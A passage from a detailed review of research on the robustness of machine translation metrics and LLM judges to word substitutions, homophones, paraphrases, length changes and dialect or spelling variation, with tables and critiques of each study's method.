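- The Faster Genetic Algorithm replaces words with neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space. It keeps a population of 30 edited versions and improves them over up to 15 rounds.
- Input Reduction deletes words one at a time, starting with those that affect the score least.
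- DeepWordBug swaps, replaces, deletes and inserts letters.

Because of the circularity problem, Huang and Baldwin used no similarity check. They only limited the rise in perplexity, measured with the language model GPT-2, to 10. The table combines the three years, which gave similar results.

| Search method | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 99% | 99% | 21% |
| Faster Genetic Algorithm | 74% | 77% | 12% |
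| Input Reduction | 41% | 32% | 51% |
| DeepWordBug | 9% | 9% | 13% |

Because nothing in the search protected the meaning, these rates don't measure robustness.

The low rates for DeepWordBug are also hard to interpret. Huang and Baldwin conclude that the metrics seem insensitive to changed letters, but the perplexity limit may have blocked many of the misspellings. For example, if a sentence has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 40, a misspelling that turns one average token into three fragments, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, raises the perplexity to about 62, far over the limit. In the tests of spelling errors without such a limit, some of the same metrics showed large falls.

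The human ratings therefore matter most. Ten fluent English speakers rated 2,800 of the pairs that the searches had found, about 78 for each of the 36 combinations of three metrics, three years and four methods. In 25 of the 36, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human ratings did. The significance test treated the two sets of falls as unrelated samples, although they came from the same pairs. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so the other 11 combinations are weak evidence that the metrics were fair there.

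The edits also lowered the correlation between metrics and raters in most conditions, most of all for translations from 2022. On those, CLARE and the genetic algorithm each reduced the correlation by over 0.2 for BLEURT and over 0.4 for COMET. Huang and Baldwin suggest that both metrics learned from the weaker translations of earlier years and so score good translations with small flaws less accurately. Another explanation is that the 2022 translations were more alike in quality, so the same amount of error in the scores would hide more of the differences between them and reduce the correlation more.

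Sentence length mattered only slightly. The 500 translations on which metrics and people disagreed most averaged 19.5 words, compared with 21.9 for the full set. One changed word is a larger part of a shorter sentence, but a difference of 2.4 words is too small to explain much of the disagreement.

### The pot and the casserole

Changing "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole" illustrates the comparison. The scores are in standard deviations above or below the average translation.

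| | Before the edit | After the edit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 2.081 | −0.363 | 2.444 |
| Human raters | 1.225 | 0.274 | 0.951 |

The excess penalty is 2.444 − 0.951 = 1.493 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, the edit would have moved the translation from the top 2% to the bottom 36% of COMET scores, and from the top 11% to the top 39% of human scores. COMET scored the edited sentence below average, although people still scored it above average.

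COMET's score was 0.856 higher than the human score before the edit and 0.637 lower afterwards, so more than half of the apparent overpenalisation comes from COMET scoring the original higher than people did. The original differed from the reference in only one word, "Note" instead of "Notice", which may explain its very high score. When the starting score is inflated, the drop looks like a harsh penalty even if the metric scores the edited text correctly.

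### How much of the excess comes from selection

Huang and Baldwin had people rate only edits that had lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation. Choosing edits this way makes a metric seem to penalize them too much, even if its scores are right on average.

The metric's fall is *M* = *T* + *e*, where *T* is the fall in true quality and *e* is the metric's error, which is positive when the metric takes off too much. Suppose the error averages zero over all possible edits. A large *M* can come from a large *T*, a positive *e*, or both. If we keep only the edits with *M* > 1, we keep more of the positive errors than the negative ones, so the average error among the kept edits is above zero.

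The effect is substantial with invented but plausible numbers. Suppose true falls average 0.5 standard deviations with a spread of 0.5, and the errors average zero with the same spread. If both are normally distributed and independent, 24% of edits pass the threshold. Among those, the metric's average fall is 1.42 and the true average fall is 0.96. The metric seems to overpenalise by 0.46 standard deviations, though it is unbiased.

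A search adds a second layer of selection because it compares many edits of the same sentence. Suppose a sentence has 20 harmless synonyms, and the metric's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected fall in score is zero for any one synonym, but 0.93 for the largest fall among the 20. This matters most for CLARE's attacks on BERTScore and BLEURT, where nearly every translation passed the threshold. The threshold excluded little, but the search had already picked each edit for its effect on the score. Input Reduction deletes the words that affect the score least, so most of the selection for that method comes from the threshold.

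Huang and Baldwin report that, in most cases, metrics penalised different edits more consistently than people did. Selection could also explain this result, because the data included only edits that lowered the metric's score by at least one standard deviation. This removed the metric's smaller penalties but left the range of human penalties intact.

The metric and human scores are also in different units. Huang and Baldwin standardised each metric on the unedited translations, but standardised each rater on that person's own ratings, which included edited sentences. Inconsistent rating also makes a fall in quality look smaller, because it increases the standard deviation of the ratings. If quality has a standard deviation of 15 points and a rater's inconsistency adds another 15, the ratings have a standard deviation of about 21 points, and a true fall of 15 points counts as only 0.71 standard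 deviations. A metric's errors increase its standard deviation too, which cancels out part of this effect. The side-by-side display with highlighted words should have had the opposite effect, by making people exaggerate the damage.

The experiment shows that a simple program can find fluent edits that these metrics penalise far more than people do, but not that the metrics usually overpenalise a changed word.

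A control group of random edits would separate these two explanations. A tester would have CLARE's language model propose replacements for the same sentences, apply the same perplexity limit, and pick among the proposals at random instead of by the metric's score. The random edits should change as many words as the searched ones, and people should rate all of them, including those that barely move the score. If the metric still falls more than the ratings do, it overpenalises word changes in general; otherwise, the gap came from selecting edits that lowered the score.

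An easier check would use the existing data, which include about 930 rated pairs from attacks on each metric. A tester could use COMET to score the pairs found by attacking BLEURT. Those edits were chosen without COMET, so its errors should average out, except for any that it shares with BLEURT. The two probably share some, because both were trained on WMT's human ratings. An excess would therefore be ambiguous, but if COMET showed none, that would be good evidence that its excess on the pairs found by attacking COMET itself came from selection.

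### Checking BERTScore against itself

In their other experiment, which needed no human ratings, Huang and Baldwin searched 4,000 sampled translations for edits that BERTScore scores inconsistently. They allowed more search rounds than before, up to 15 for CLARE and 40 for the genetic algorithm. CLARE found such an edit for 4.0% of translations, the genetic algorithm for 1.1%, Input Reduction for 0.6% and DeepWordBug for none.

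One example adds the word "good" to a sentence about "a lot of Latin American ingredients". The edited version scores 0.268 standard deviations lower than the original when BERTScore compares each with the original, and 0.402 lower when it compares each with the reference. Both figures are close to the limits of 0.3 and 0.4, so the inconsistency is mild.

Some inconsistency of this kind follows from the arithmetic of cosine similarity, which is not a true distance. If the original vector is at an angle of 20 degrees from the reference vector and an edit moves it 5 degrees further away, the similarity between the original and edited vectors is 0.996, a loss of 0.004. But the similarity with the reference falls from 0.940 to 0.906, a loss of 0.033, almost nine times as large. BERTScore averages many such similarities, so it can penalise a small edit heavily when the translation already differs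 from the reference, even if its vectors represent every word accurately. It is therefore reassuring that a determined search succeeded so rarely, though a user may still not want a metric with this property.

### Homophones in the source text

Chinese internet users often disguise swear words by writing them with other characters that sound the same. In *Automatically Generating Chinese Homophone Words to Probe Machine Translation Estimation Systems*, Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2025) used this habit to test QE metrics. They collected 167 microblog posts containing one of five such words, replaced the word with another homophone, and left the English translation unchanged. A robust metric should give the translation the same score, because the post's meaning hasn't changed.

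To find replacements, the researchers converted each word to Pinyin, which spells its pronunciation in Latin letters. They then listed other characters with the same sound, ignoring tone, and dropped the rare ones, which left 172 candidates. Two regular users of the platform Weibo rated from 1 to 5 how well each candidate could replace the original, and the researchers kept the best five for each word.

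Qian and colleagues compared how well scores from before and after the edit correlated with human ratings of the translations, rather than comparing the scores directly. They also tested sensitivity by having a translator correct only the slang word in each translation, and by substituting a complete human translation. The table shows five of their nine systems. "Fine-tuned" systems were trained further on ratings of similar posts.

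| System | Spearman correlation, original posts | Range over five replacements | Score rose when slang was corrected | Score rose for human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.25 to 0.28 | 23% | 53% |
| TransQuest, fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.28 | 46% | 56% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.12 | 67% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-67B, prompted | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 57% | 74% |
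| DeepSeek-67B, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.35 | 82% | 90% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that larger language models are more stable and robust. This is roughly right among the language models, but the fine-tuned CometKiwi and TransQuest were more stable than any of them. CometKiwi's stability is not very useful, because its score rose in only 23% of cases when the translator corrected the wrong word. The fine-tuned DeepSeek had the best balance, because it usually detected the correction and its correlation never fell below 0.23. All of these language models are now old, so we can infer little about current judges from these figures.

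The changes in correlation are also uncertain. With 167 posts, a correlation of about 0.2 has a standard error of nearly 0.08, although the error of a difference between two correlations on the same posts is probably smaller. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the change in the prompted models' correlations. For one of the other systems, the best-rated replacements lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.18 to 0.01 but left the Spearman correlation at about 0.19, which suggests that a few extreme scores caused the fall.

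Some of the replacements were not equivalent to the original words either. The fifth-best ones had average ratings between 1.5 and 3.75, so several would have read awkwardly. The best ones all had a rating of 5, but most are the undisguised swear words. With the swear word spelled out, a metric might be better able to detect that the translation had missed the insult, and correctly give the translation a lower score.

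### Why synonyms can leave COMET almost unmoved

Kulkarni and colleagues reported in 2025 that replacing words with synonyms had minimal impact on COMET in six Indian languages, and described the metric as robust to such changes. This seems to contradict Huang and Baldwin, who list word substitution among the most effective attacks. Both results can be true because the experiments differ in several ways.

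The two studies differ mainly in how the researchers chose synonyms. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced words without checking how COMET's score changed, so their result describes typical synonyms. Huang and Baldwin searched for the synonyms that lowered the score most. In the example with 20 harmless synonyms, the first approach would find an average fall of zero and the second a fall of 0.93 standard deviations, even though the metric and the list of words are the same.

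The results for COMET are also less decisive than the conclusions suggest. The genetic algorithm, the search most like synonym replacement, failed to lower COMET's score by one standard deviation for 88% of translations. BERTScore and BLEURT scores were easy to lower.

Kulkarni and colleagues also altered the references, while Huang and Baldwin altered the machine translations. Replacing a word in the reference can either create or remove a match with the machine translation, and these effects partly cancel out in an average.

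A small percentage fall can also matter. Kulkarni and colleagues report falls relative to the original score, so a 1% fall from a COMET score of 85 out of 100 is 0.85 points. According to Kocmi and colleagues, a difference between two systems on COMET-22 becomes fairly reliable at 0.56 points, which is less than that fall. If one system regularly chose less common synonyms than another, a fall of this size could make it look worse.

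COMET's score may change little when a synonym replaces a word either because COMET detects that the meaning is the same or because changing any single word has little effect on the score. The synonym results are not evidence that COMET detects synonyms in the four languages where negation also had little effect. The evidence is better for Tamil and Telugu, where negation lowered the score a great deal and synonyms did not.

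## Rewriting sentences and changing their length

A translator who rewords a sentence rarely changes only one word. "The meeting was postponed to Friday because the director is ill" might become "With the director off sick, they've moved the meeting to Friday". The new version has a different word order, sounds more casual and adds an unnamed "they". Paraphrases reflect the variation between competent translators better than synonyms do, but they are harder to test with because a rewrite can change length, register, emphasis and detail at once.

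### Three ways to get a paraphrase

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase German reference translations. In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists changed very little. The researchers then told them to change as much as possible, and suggested noting down the key concepts and writing a new version without looking at the original. The resulting sentences were varied, but raters scored them lower than the original references for how well they expressed the source's meaning. One set's score fell from 85.3 to 81.8 out of 100, and another's from 86.7 to 80.8.

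Freitag and colleagues suspect that the rating method caused part of the drop, because a translation that follows the source's word order is easier to check. But free rewriting also shifts emphasis. In one reference, the bells of St. Martin's fall silent because churches in Harlem have problems. In a paraphrase, the problems of Harlem's churches silence the bells. The facts are the same, but the emphasis moves from the bells to the problems.

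Back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back, is cheaper. In *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora* (2022), human evaluators found that back-translation with beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, gave the most faithful and fluent paraphrases of the methods compared. It also gave the least varied paraphrases, because it tended to copy the original. *ParaCotta* (2022) reports worse results for meaning. On 100 Indonesian sentences, back-translation scored 78.1 for similarity of meaning, against 83.5 to 88.9 for models trained on paraphrases. The paper's explanation is that each of the two translation steps can add an error. Both results can be right because the studies compared back-translation with different methods. Back-translation can also lose distinctions that the other language doesn't make. A German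 sentence translated through English may come back with the familiar "du" changed to the formal "Sie".

The third way is to prompt a language model, and the results then depend heavily on the prompt. Annotators for *Say It Another Way* (2025) checked such paraphrases for errors. A model asked to change only prepositions turned "the family with young kids" into "the family alongside young kids", which is unnatural. Other paraphrases changed the meaning or ignored the instructions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that keeps a paraphrase only if its word overlap with the original is below 0.8 and an LLM judge accepts it as equivalent. The overlap limit removes near-copies, but using a judge brings back the circularity problem.

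A paraphrase can be better or worse than the original even when its meaning is exactly the same. *perturber* offers changes of register as a separate edit so that a tester can study them on their own. According to its documentation, plain paraphrasing mixes several effects. In a manual analysis, *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that automatic metrics mostly matched human judgments but missed differences in register and tended to score literal translations too high. A paraphrase in the wrong register may therefore be worse than the original without scoring lower, which would make the metric look more robust than it is.

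### Adding correct text to a passage

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran two experiments on length, in a paper first posted in October 2025 and since revised. They tested QE metrics on translations between English and ten other languages. Three were learned metrics (MetricX-24 QE, CometKiwi and xCOMET-XL). The others were LLM judges, which listed each translation's errors by MQM category.

The first experiment used error-free translations joined into passages of one to five segments. The metrics predicted more errors as the passages grew, even though the correct number was always zero. In 80.1% of 472 documents, MetricX-24 QE scored the first five segments together lower than the first segment alone. The share ranged from 68.8% for Arabic to 90.7% for Japanese. A filter with a fixed threshold could therefore keep a good segment but discard the good document that contains it. Versions of MetricX-24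 that use a reference translation had the same bias, but it was weaker, perhaps because the reference indicates how long a good translation should be.

Predicting more errors in a longer passage may be reasonable, since MQM adds up penalties and a translator has more chances to make a mistake. These passages had no errors, but a regression metric learns to predict the average penalty of all the texts it can't distinguish from them. If segments that look flawless have an average penalty of 0.5 points, because a few contain errors the metric can't detect, the best prediction is 0.5 for one segment and 2.5 for five. Those predictions are right on average over all such passages, but they are too high for passages that researchers chose because they were flawless, and the excess grows with every segment.

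A fall in score is therefore weak evidence that a metric penalises length itself. Better evidence would come from scoring each segment separately, adding up the penalties, and comparing the total with the penalty for the whole passage. If the penalty for the whole passage is larger than the total, length must be adding to the penalty.

LLM judges show the opposite difference. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the same WMT translations, which contained real errors, in pieces averaging 103, 507 or 2,713 tokens. The judges marked far fewer errors in a long text than in its segments taken one at a time. For English–German documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens, while the lists for the separate segments came to about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu suggest that this is because the models tend to give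 short answers, since 99% of ordinary chat responses have fewer than 516 tokens.

The two studies can both be right. Suppose a judge marks one error in each of five segments when it scores them separately, but only three errors when it scores the whole passage. Its penalty rises from one error for a single segment to three for the passage, which matches what Zhang, Xu and colleagues found. But three is fewer than the five errors it marked separately, which matches what Domhan and Zhu found.

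Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, also ranked translation systems less accurately because they missed errors. Longer examples in the prompt helped only a little. Showing the judge the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time worked better, as did fine-tuning GPT-4o on texts of several lengths. However, a judge asked about single sentences cannot penalise the omission of a whole sentence.

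### Two lengths for the same content

Growing a passage from one segment to five adds content as well as length. In their second experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead compared two translations of the same source, one longer than the other. An automatic quality check left 1,851 translation pairs. For each language pair, two professional bilingual annotators then read the source and both versions, without labels marking the shorter one, and assessed accuracy and fluency under MQM. A translation pair stayed in only if both annotators independently judged the versions equal in overall quality. This removed 92 pairs, leaving 1,759.

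In the table, 50% is again the ideal, with ties counted as half.

| Metric | Kind | Usable pairs | Ties | Preferred the shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | learned | 1,759 | 0.0% | 55.3% |
| MetricX-24 QE | learned | 1,759 | 0.5% | 54.2% |
| xCOMET-XL | learned | 1,759 | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 731 | 14.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 940 | 18.2% | 49.5% |
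| Gemini-2.5-Flash | LLM judge | 1,759 | 11.7% | 41.5% |

With 1,759 pairs, the margin of error is about ±2.3 points. The learned metrics therefore have a small but detectable bias toward shorter versions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash has a larger bias toward longer ones. The two open-weight judges are close to neutral, but they often produced output that a program could not read, mostly on long texts. The evidence that they are neutral is therefore stronger for short translations than for long ones.

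The annotators may have missed small differences in quality. If the shorter versions were slightly better, an accurate metric could score them higher in 54% of pairs. But that can't explain why Gemini rated the longer versions in the same pairs higher, so the learned metrics and Gemini can't all be unbiased.

The metric also has a much stronger preference that the averages don't show. The next table gives the share of pairs in which the metric preferred the shorter version. It pools the study's results for the ten languages and separates them by direction and by how many more tokens the longer version had.

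| Metric and direction | 0–20 tokens | 20–40 tokens | Over 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi, into English | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| CometKiwi, out of English | 50% | 47% | 53% |
| MetricX-24 QE, into English | 51% | 54% | 51% |
| MetricX-24 QE, out of English | 54% | 59% | 61% |

For translations into English, CometKiwi's preference for the shorter version rises to three quarters of pairs when the lengths differ most. With 115 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so chance can't explain the preference. A system that used CometKiwi to choose among English candidates of different lengths would therefore tend to produce shorter translations, even when the longer ones were just as good.

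Some languages need more words than others, and a metric might prefer whichever version is closer to the usual length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this by correlating each language's typical expansion in translation with each metric's preference for shorter versions. Only one of their 24 correlations was significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. But that one was for CometKiwi on translations into English, where the preference for shorter versions is strongest, so typical length may still play a part there. With only ten languages, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

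### Why MetricX-24 penalises long passages

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trace MetricX-24's growing penalty to its training data. They joined neighbouring WMT segments into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens and found that longer blocks were less often free of errors. Length alone explains some of this. If 60% of segments are error-free and errors occur independently, only 8% of five-segment blocks are error-free. MetricX-24 also gave longer blocks perfect scores less often. It had apparently learned that long texts usually contain errors, which is true of ordinary translations but leads it to penalise long translations that have none.

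To test this explanation, they retrained the metric to predict errors per unit of length:

$$\text{error density} = \frac{\text{error score}}{\text{segment length}} .$$

After training, they multiplied each predicted density by the text's length to get an ordinary error score. This length normalisation made the distribution of predicted densities nearly the same for short and long texts. In the experiment with growing passages, it reduced the bias for passages longer than three segments.

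The retrained metric agreed with human ratings about as well as before. Its accuracy at ranking systems rose from 86.9% to 87.8% on single sentences and fell from 85.9% to 84.7% on blocks of up to 2,000 tokens. The small drop on blocks may mean that length had been a useful clue to the quality of real long translations, which gives some support to the objection about longer passages.

Normalisation can't remove the whole effect, because even a small constant density of predicted errors produces a total penalty that grows with length. If the metric predicts 0.005 error points per token for a flawless text, the penalty is 0.5 points at 100 tokens and 2.5 points at 500.

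The researchers also argue that a larger model would not solve the problem. For translations out of English, the small, medium and large versions of MetricX-24 rated the shorter candidate better in 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of pairs. But these pairs had equal content, so the figures are weak evidence about whether a larger model would penalise growing passages less, which is the effect that the training data are supposed to explain.

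### A paraphrase against a near-copy with an error

A metric that relies on shared wording should prefer a sentence that copies the reference but gets one fact wrong to a correct sentence in different words. In 2023, Chen and Eger, in *MENLI*, built a test around this choice. For each reference *r*, they took a paraphrase that looked as different as possible and a near-copy with a single kind of error. A metric *m* passes if

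$$m(r, \text{paraphrase}) > m(r, \text{near-copy with error}).$$

Some of the paraphrases came from PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled as paraphrases or not. Others were made by translating sentences into German and back. Nine of the twelve kinds of error changed the content, including wrong names, numbers and pronouns, omissions, and reversed negations. The other three were jumbled word order, spelling mistakes, and verbs that did not agree with their subjects.

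Chen and Eger also proposed metrics based on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An NLI model estimates the probability *e* that the first text entails the second. Two sentences with the same meaning should entail each other, so their metric averages both directions:

$$m(r,h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[e(r \to h) + e(h \to r)\big].$$

The table gives the share of choices each metric got right (guessing would get 50%) and its correlation with human ratings of ordinary translations.

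| Metric | Content errors | All errors | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level BLEU | 27.2% | 32.9% | 0.380 |
| BERTScore | 60.9% | 65.3% | 0.620 |
| COMET | 67.0% | 67.4% | 0.676 |
| BARTScore (F-score) | 77.8% | 78.4% | 0.593 |
| BLEURT | 79.8% | 74.8% | 0.708 |
| NLI metric, RoBERTa | 92.1% | 85.0% | 0.451 |
| NLI metric, DeBERTa | 92.3% | 86.6% | 0.439 |

BERTScore, which only matches embeddings, did modestly better than chance. The NLI metrics handled content changes best, but they were close to chance on most fluency errors, and only BLEU agreed less with human ratings. A misspelling that leaves the logic of a sentence intact should have little effect on an NLI metric's score. Averaging BERTScore with the RoBERTa NLI metric, which was given a weight of 0.2, improved BERTScore's accuracy by about 24% and its correlation with human ratings by about 4%.

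For a reference that describes the choice of US president as "critically important for Mexicans", COMET scored a copy with "not critically important" higher than the paraphrase (1.086 against 1.067). This kind of failure does not show whether COMET penalized the paraphrase too much or the negation too little. Scoring an exact copy of the reference as well would distinguish the two, because both penalties could then be measured from that copy's score.

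Some paraphrases also lost details. In one reference, an organisation "downgraded Mali to 'not free'". In the back-translation, it "classified Mali as unfree", which no longer implies that Mali had been rated higher before. A slightly lower score would be fair, but BLEURT made a clear mistake by scoring the paraphrase lower (0.787) than a copy in which "Melissa" replaced "Mali" (0.834).

Chen and Eger made their test difficult by making the correct option look less like the reference than the wrong one. Karpinska and colleagues found that recent metrics usually scored above 95% when choosing between a translation and a damaged version of it. In Chen and Eger's test, metrics were 2 to 15 points less accurate on the original PAWS paraphrases than on back-translations of the same sentences, which stayed closer to the reference. The NLI metrics lost only about 2 points. A metric that fails this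 test may still rank ordinary translations well, as BLEURT's correlation shows.

### Paraphrases that native speakers approved

Kulkarni and colleagues made more effort than most to check their paraphrases. They had GPT-4.1 reword human-written news summaries in their six Indian languages. They instructed it to use different words and sentence structures, keep roughly the same length, tone and style, and not add, remove or infer anything. These instructions were meant to prevent the side effects that paraphrasing usually has.

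Two native speakers of each language then checked the paraphrases for meaning, grammar, clarity and detail. The first made small corrections to borderline cases, and the second verified the result. Only paraphrases that both approved stayed in the test. COMET's scores hardly changed in any of the six languages when these paraphrases were the references.

The careful checking makes it unlikely that large changes of meaning cancelled out in the averages. COMET's scores also fell clearly when the researchers removed a key sentence, so the metric was not simply unresponsive to summaries.

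But the result is about summaries, and COMET was built for translations. Two summaries of an article can differ much more than two translations of a sentence. In Hindi, the summaries by GPT-4o mini averaged 268 tokens and the human ones 145. If a machine summary already shares little wording with the reference, rewording the reference can't remove many matches, so the same test on translations would be more demanding. COMET's correlation with human ratings of the summaries was also only 0.20 to 0.25, so its scores were stable but not very accurate.

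### Rewording by a language model can raise scores

In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (October 2025), Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues took four systems that translate weather forecasts from German Sign Language into written German. They used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the 642 translations from each system and left the references unchanged. The table shows the scores before and after paraphrasing. GEMBA prompts a language model for a score from 0 to 100, and its figures are averages over four judges: GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.1-8B.

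| System | BLEU | BLEURT-20 | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signformer | 14.8 → 5.7 | 0.425 → 0.452 | 58.8 → 60.1 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 → 10.0 | 0.484 → 0.537 | 62.9 → 68.0 |
| SpaMo | 22.2 → 9.3 | 0.542 → 0.558 | 69.9 → 71.6 |
| TwoStream-SLT | 28.2 → 12.7 | 0.597 → 0.604 | 75.5 → 76.8 |

BLEU scores fell by more than half, but the learned metric and the judges scored the reworded versions higher. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that LLM judges give higher scores to text in the style of language models.

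The rewording may also have improved the translations, because the prompt asked for "a natural and fluent form". The results for SEM-SLT support this. The judges had rated its output the least fluent of the four, and it gained the most, with its average fluency rising from 3.65 to 4.03 out of 5. For SpaMo and TwoStream-SLT, fluency hardly changed but GEMBA still rose by more than a point, which could reflect a bias in GEMBA toward the model's wording. Nobody rated the paraphrases, so we can't tell from this study how much of each gain was deserved.

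One example is harder to defend. In the reference, the weather gradually calms down over the weekend, while SpaMo's translation predicts calm, fairly dry winter weather. GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase kept the invented dry weather and changed little except "verbreitet" (in many places) to "weitgehend" (largely), yet the GEMBA score rose from 65 to 85. Yazdani and colleagues picked this example from a set of extreme cases and note that paraphrasing left the score unchanged or lowered it in most of the examples they examined.

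A more recent metric is designed to ignore wording. In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) have the language model Qwen2.5-32B write multiple-choice questions about the reference. The model then answers them using only the translation, and the score is the share of correct answers. To test the metric, they used groups of human paraphrases from WMT 2019 and groups of independent translations from WMT 2021. They took the gap between the average score for renderings of the same sentence and the average for unrelated sentences, and divided it by the variation within a group. A high ratio means that differences in wording affect the score much less than differences in content.

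On the paraphrases, the ratio was 12.5 for the question-answering metric and 2.1 for BLEU. On the independent translations, the ratios were 23.0 and 3.1, respectively. Ranum and colleagues compared their metric only with BLEU here, and BLEU is easy to beat on paraphrases. Their metric was worse at detecting small changes that reverse a sentence's meaning. In English, true paraphrases scored 95.4% on average, but pairs with nearly the same words and a different meaning scored 55.7%, because swapping one or two participants leaves most of the questions answerable.

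## Changing dialect or script

An English translator can write "colour" or "color", and a Marathi speaker can type the same message in Devanagari or in Latin letters. Both versions are accepted, so if a metric scores them differently, the gap can't be a fair penalty for an error, as it might be with a misspelling or a missing comma. A change of spelling or script also keeps the same words, so the tester doesn't need a similarity model to check the meaning. Changes of dialect are harder to check because they usually replace some words too.

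There is still one good reason for a score to change, which is that the dialect may be wrong for the audience, as when a translation for readers in Brazil uses European Portuguese vocabulary. *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines two goals. A dialect-robust metric gives the same score to texts that say the same thing in different dialects. A dialect-aware metric also receives a label for the requested dialect and gives the matching text a higher score.

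### British and American spelling

In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested the smallest of these changes, British versus American spelling, as part of a challenge set for the 2025 WMT evaluation. They wrote 20 English segments from Czech–English news data in both spellings and had metrics score each version as a translation from Czech. Only the QE metrics, which don't use the reference, are informative, because the reference matched one version exactly. Three QE metrics took part, including mr7.2.1, which prompts Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Polycand-2, a COMET-style metric that also takes two other translations of the same source as input.

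| Metric | American scored higher | Equal | British scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| mr7.2.1 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Polycand-2 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

CometKiwi's even split means it has no consistent bias, but the spelling still changed its score in 18 of 20 cases. Polycand-2 leans towards American spelling, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. Its extra translations may be the cause, if they used American spelling. Knowles and colleagues warn that 20 pairs are too few for broader conclusions, and the counts don't show how large the differences were.

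They also submitted the set three times, labelling the target language as English, British English or American English. The label did not change which version scored higher, so none of these metrics is dialect-aware in practice. Some even ignore which language the translation is in. In 18 Japanese–Chinese cases, the researchers compared a translation that mixed Chinese and English with one entirely in English. CometKiwi scored the English text higher in 17 cases and MetricX-25 in 16, while mr7.2.1 scored the mixed text higher every time.

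### Regional varieties of a language

Few metrics give exactly equal scores to two dialects, so Sun and colleagues also use a weaker criterion. Let *y* be a sentence, *y*′ the same content in another dialect, and *ỹ* a version with a small edit that changes the meaning. With *m*(*a*, *b*) as the score of one text against the other, a robust metric should satisfy

$$m(y, y') > m(y, \tilde y).$$

The English test compared US sentences with versions that contain features of Indian English. For example, "as recently as April" becomes "recently only in April" in the dialect version and "as recently as May" in the damaged one. The Portuguese and Mandarin tests compared human translations of the same English sentence into two varieties of each language (Brazilian and European Portuguese, mainland and Taiwanese Mandarin). The damaged version was a machine translation of an altered English sentence.

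The table shows how often each metric scored the dialect version above the damaged one. Guessing would give 50%. The last four rows are metrics that Sun and colleagues trained on WMT ratings, starting from two sizes of the multilingual language model mT5.

| Metric | English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 46% | 35% | 36% |
| YiSi | 53% | 36% | 46% |
| PRISM | 51% | 53% | 47% |
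| BLEURT-20 | 53% | 59% | 59% |
| mT5-XL | 55% | 57% | 51% |
| mT5-XL with dialect training | 54% | 65% | 59% |
| mT5-XXL | 57% | 82% | 74% |
| mT5-XXL with dialect training | 57% | 81% | 74% |

Even BLEURT, the best of the existing metrics, did only slightly better than chance. Dialect is not the only reason, because two human translators choose different words and sentence structures even when they write the same variety, and the damaged text is a machine translation that may follow the English more closely. Sun and colleagues argue that the problem is specific to dialect because the metrics could distinguish an undamaged machine translation from a damaged one. But that is an easier task, since those two texts came from the same system and nearly the same source. Two human translations into the same variety would have been a better control.

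The dialect training, called NANO, happens before the model is trained on any human ratings. The model is given a sentence with a label such as "Indian English" and learns to predict whether the label fits. The labels cover 95 regional variants of ten languages and come partly from the country code in each web address. The training helped mT5-XL but made almost no difference to mT5-XXL. In this experiment, using a larger model helped more than the dialect training. The training did not reduce agreement with human ratings of ordinary translations at either size.

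To test dialect awareness, Sun and colleagues had their metrics score mainland and Taiwanese texts with the right or the wrong dialect label. With NANO, mT5-XL gave texts of both varieties a higher average score when the label was right, but mT5-XXL gave the Taiwanese texts a higher average score with the wrong label (0.78) than with the right one (0.75).

Dialect awareness matters most when the task is to translate into a dialect, because a perfectly dialect-robust metric would miss output in the wrong dialect. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for marking errors by linguistic level, found that translations from English into Arabic dialects failed mainly in sociolinguistic ways, such as not keeping to the target dialect.

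### Swiss German, which has no standard spelling

A metric can learn the separate spelling rules of Brazilian and European Portuguese from enough text, but Swiss German has no such rules, and two people from the same town may spell a word differently. For *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2023), translators put 1,997 English news sentences into the dialects of Bern and Zurich. Native speakers then rated the output of ten translation systems per dialect on a continuous scale up to 100.

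From the translations rated 100, the researchers built groups of three. Two are correct translations of the same sentence, and the third changes the meaning of one of them:

- A: "Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde" (six members of staff have been treated for injuries)
- B: "Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde" (the same)
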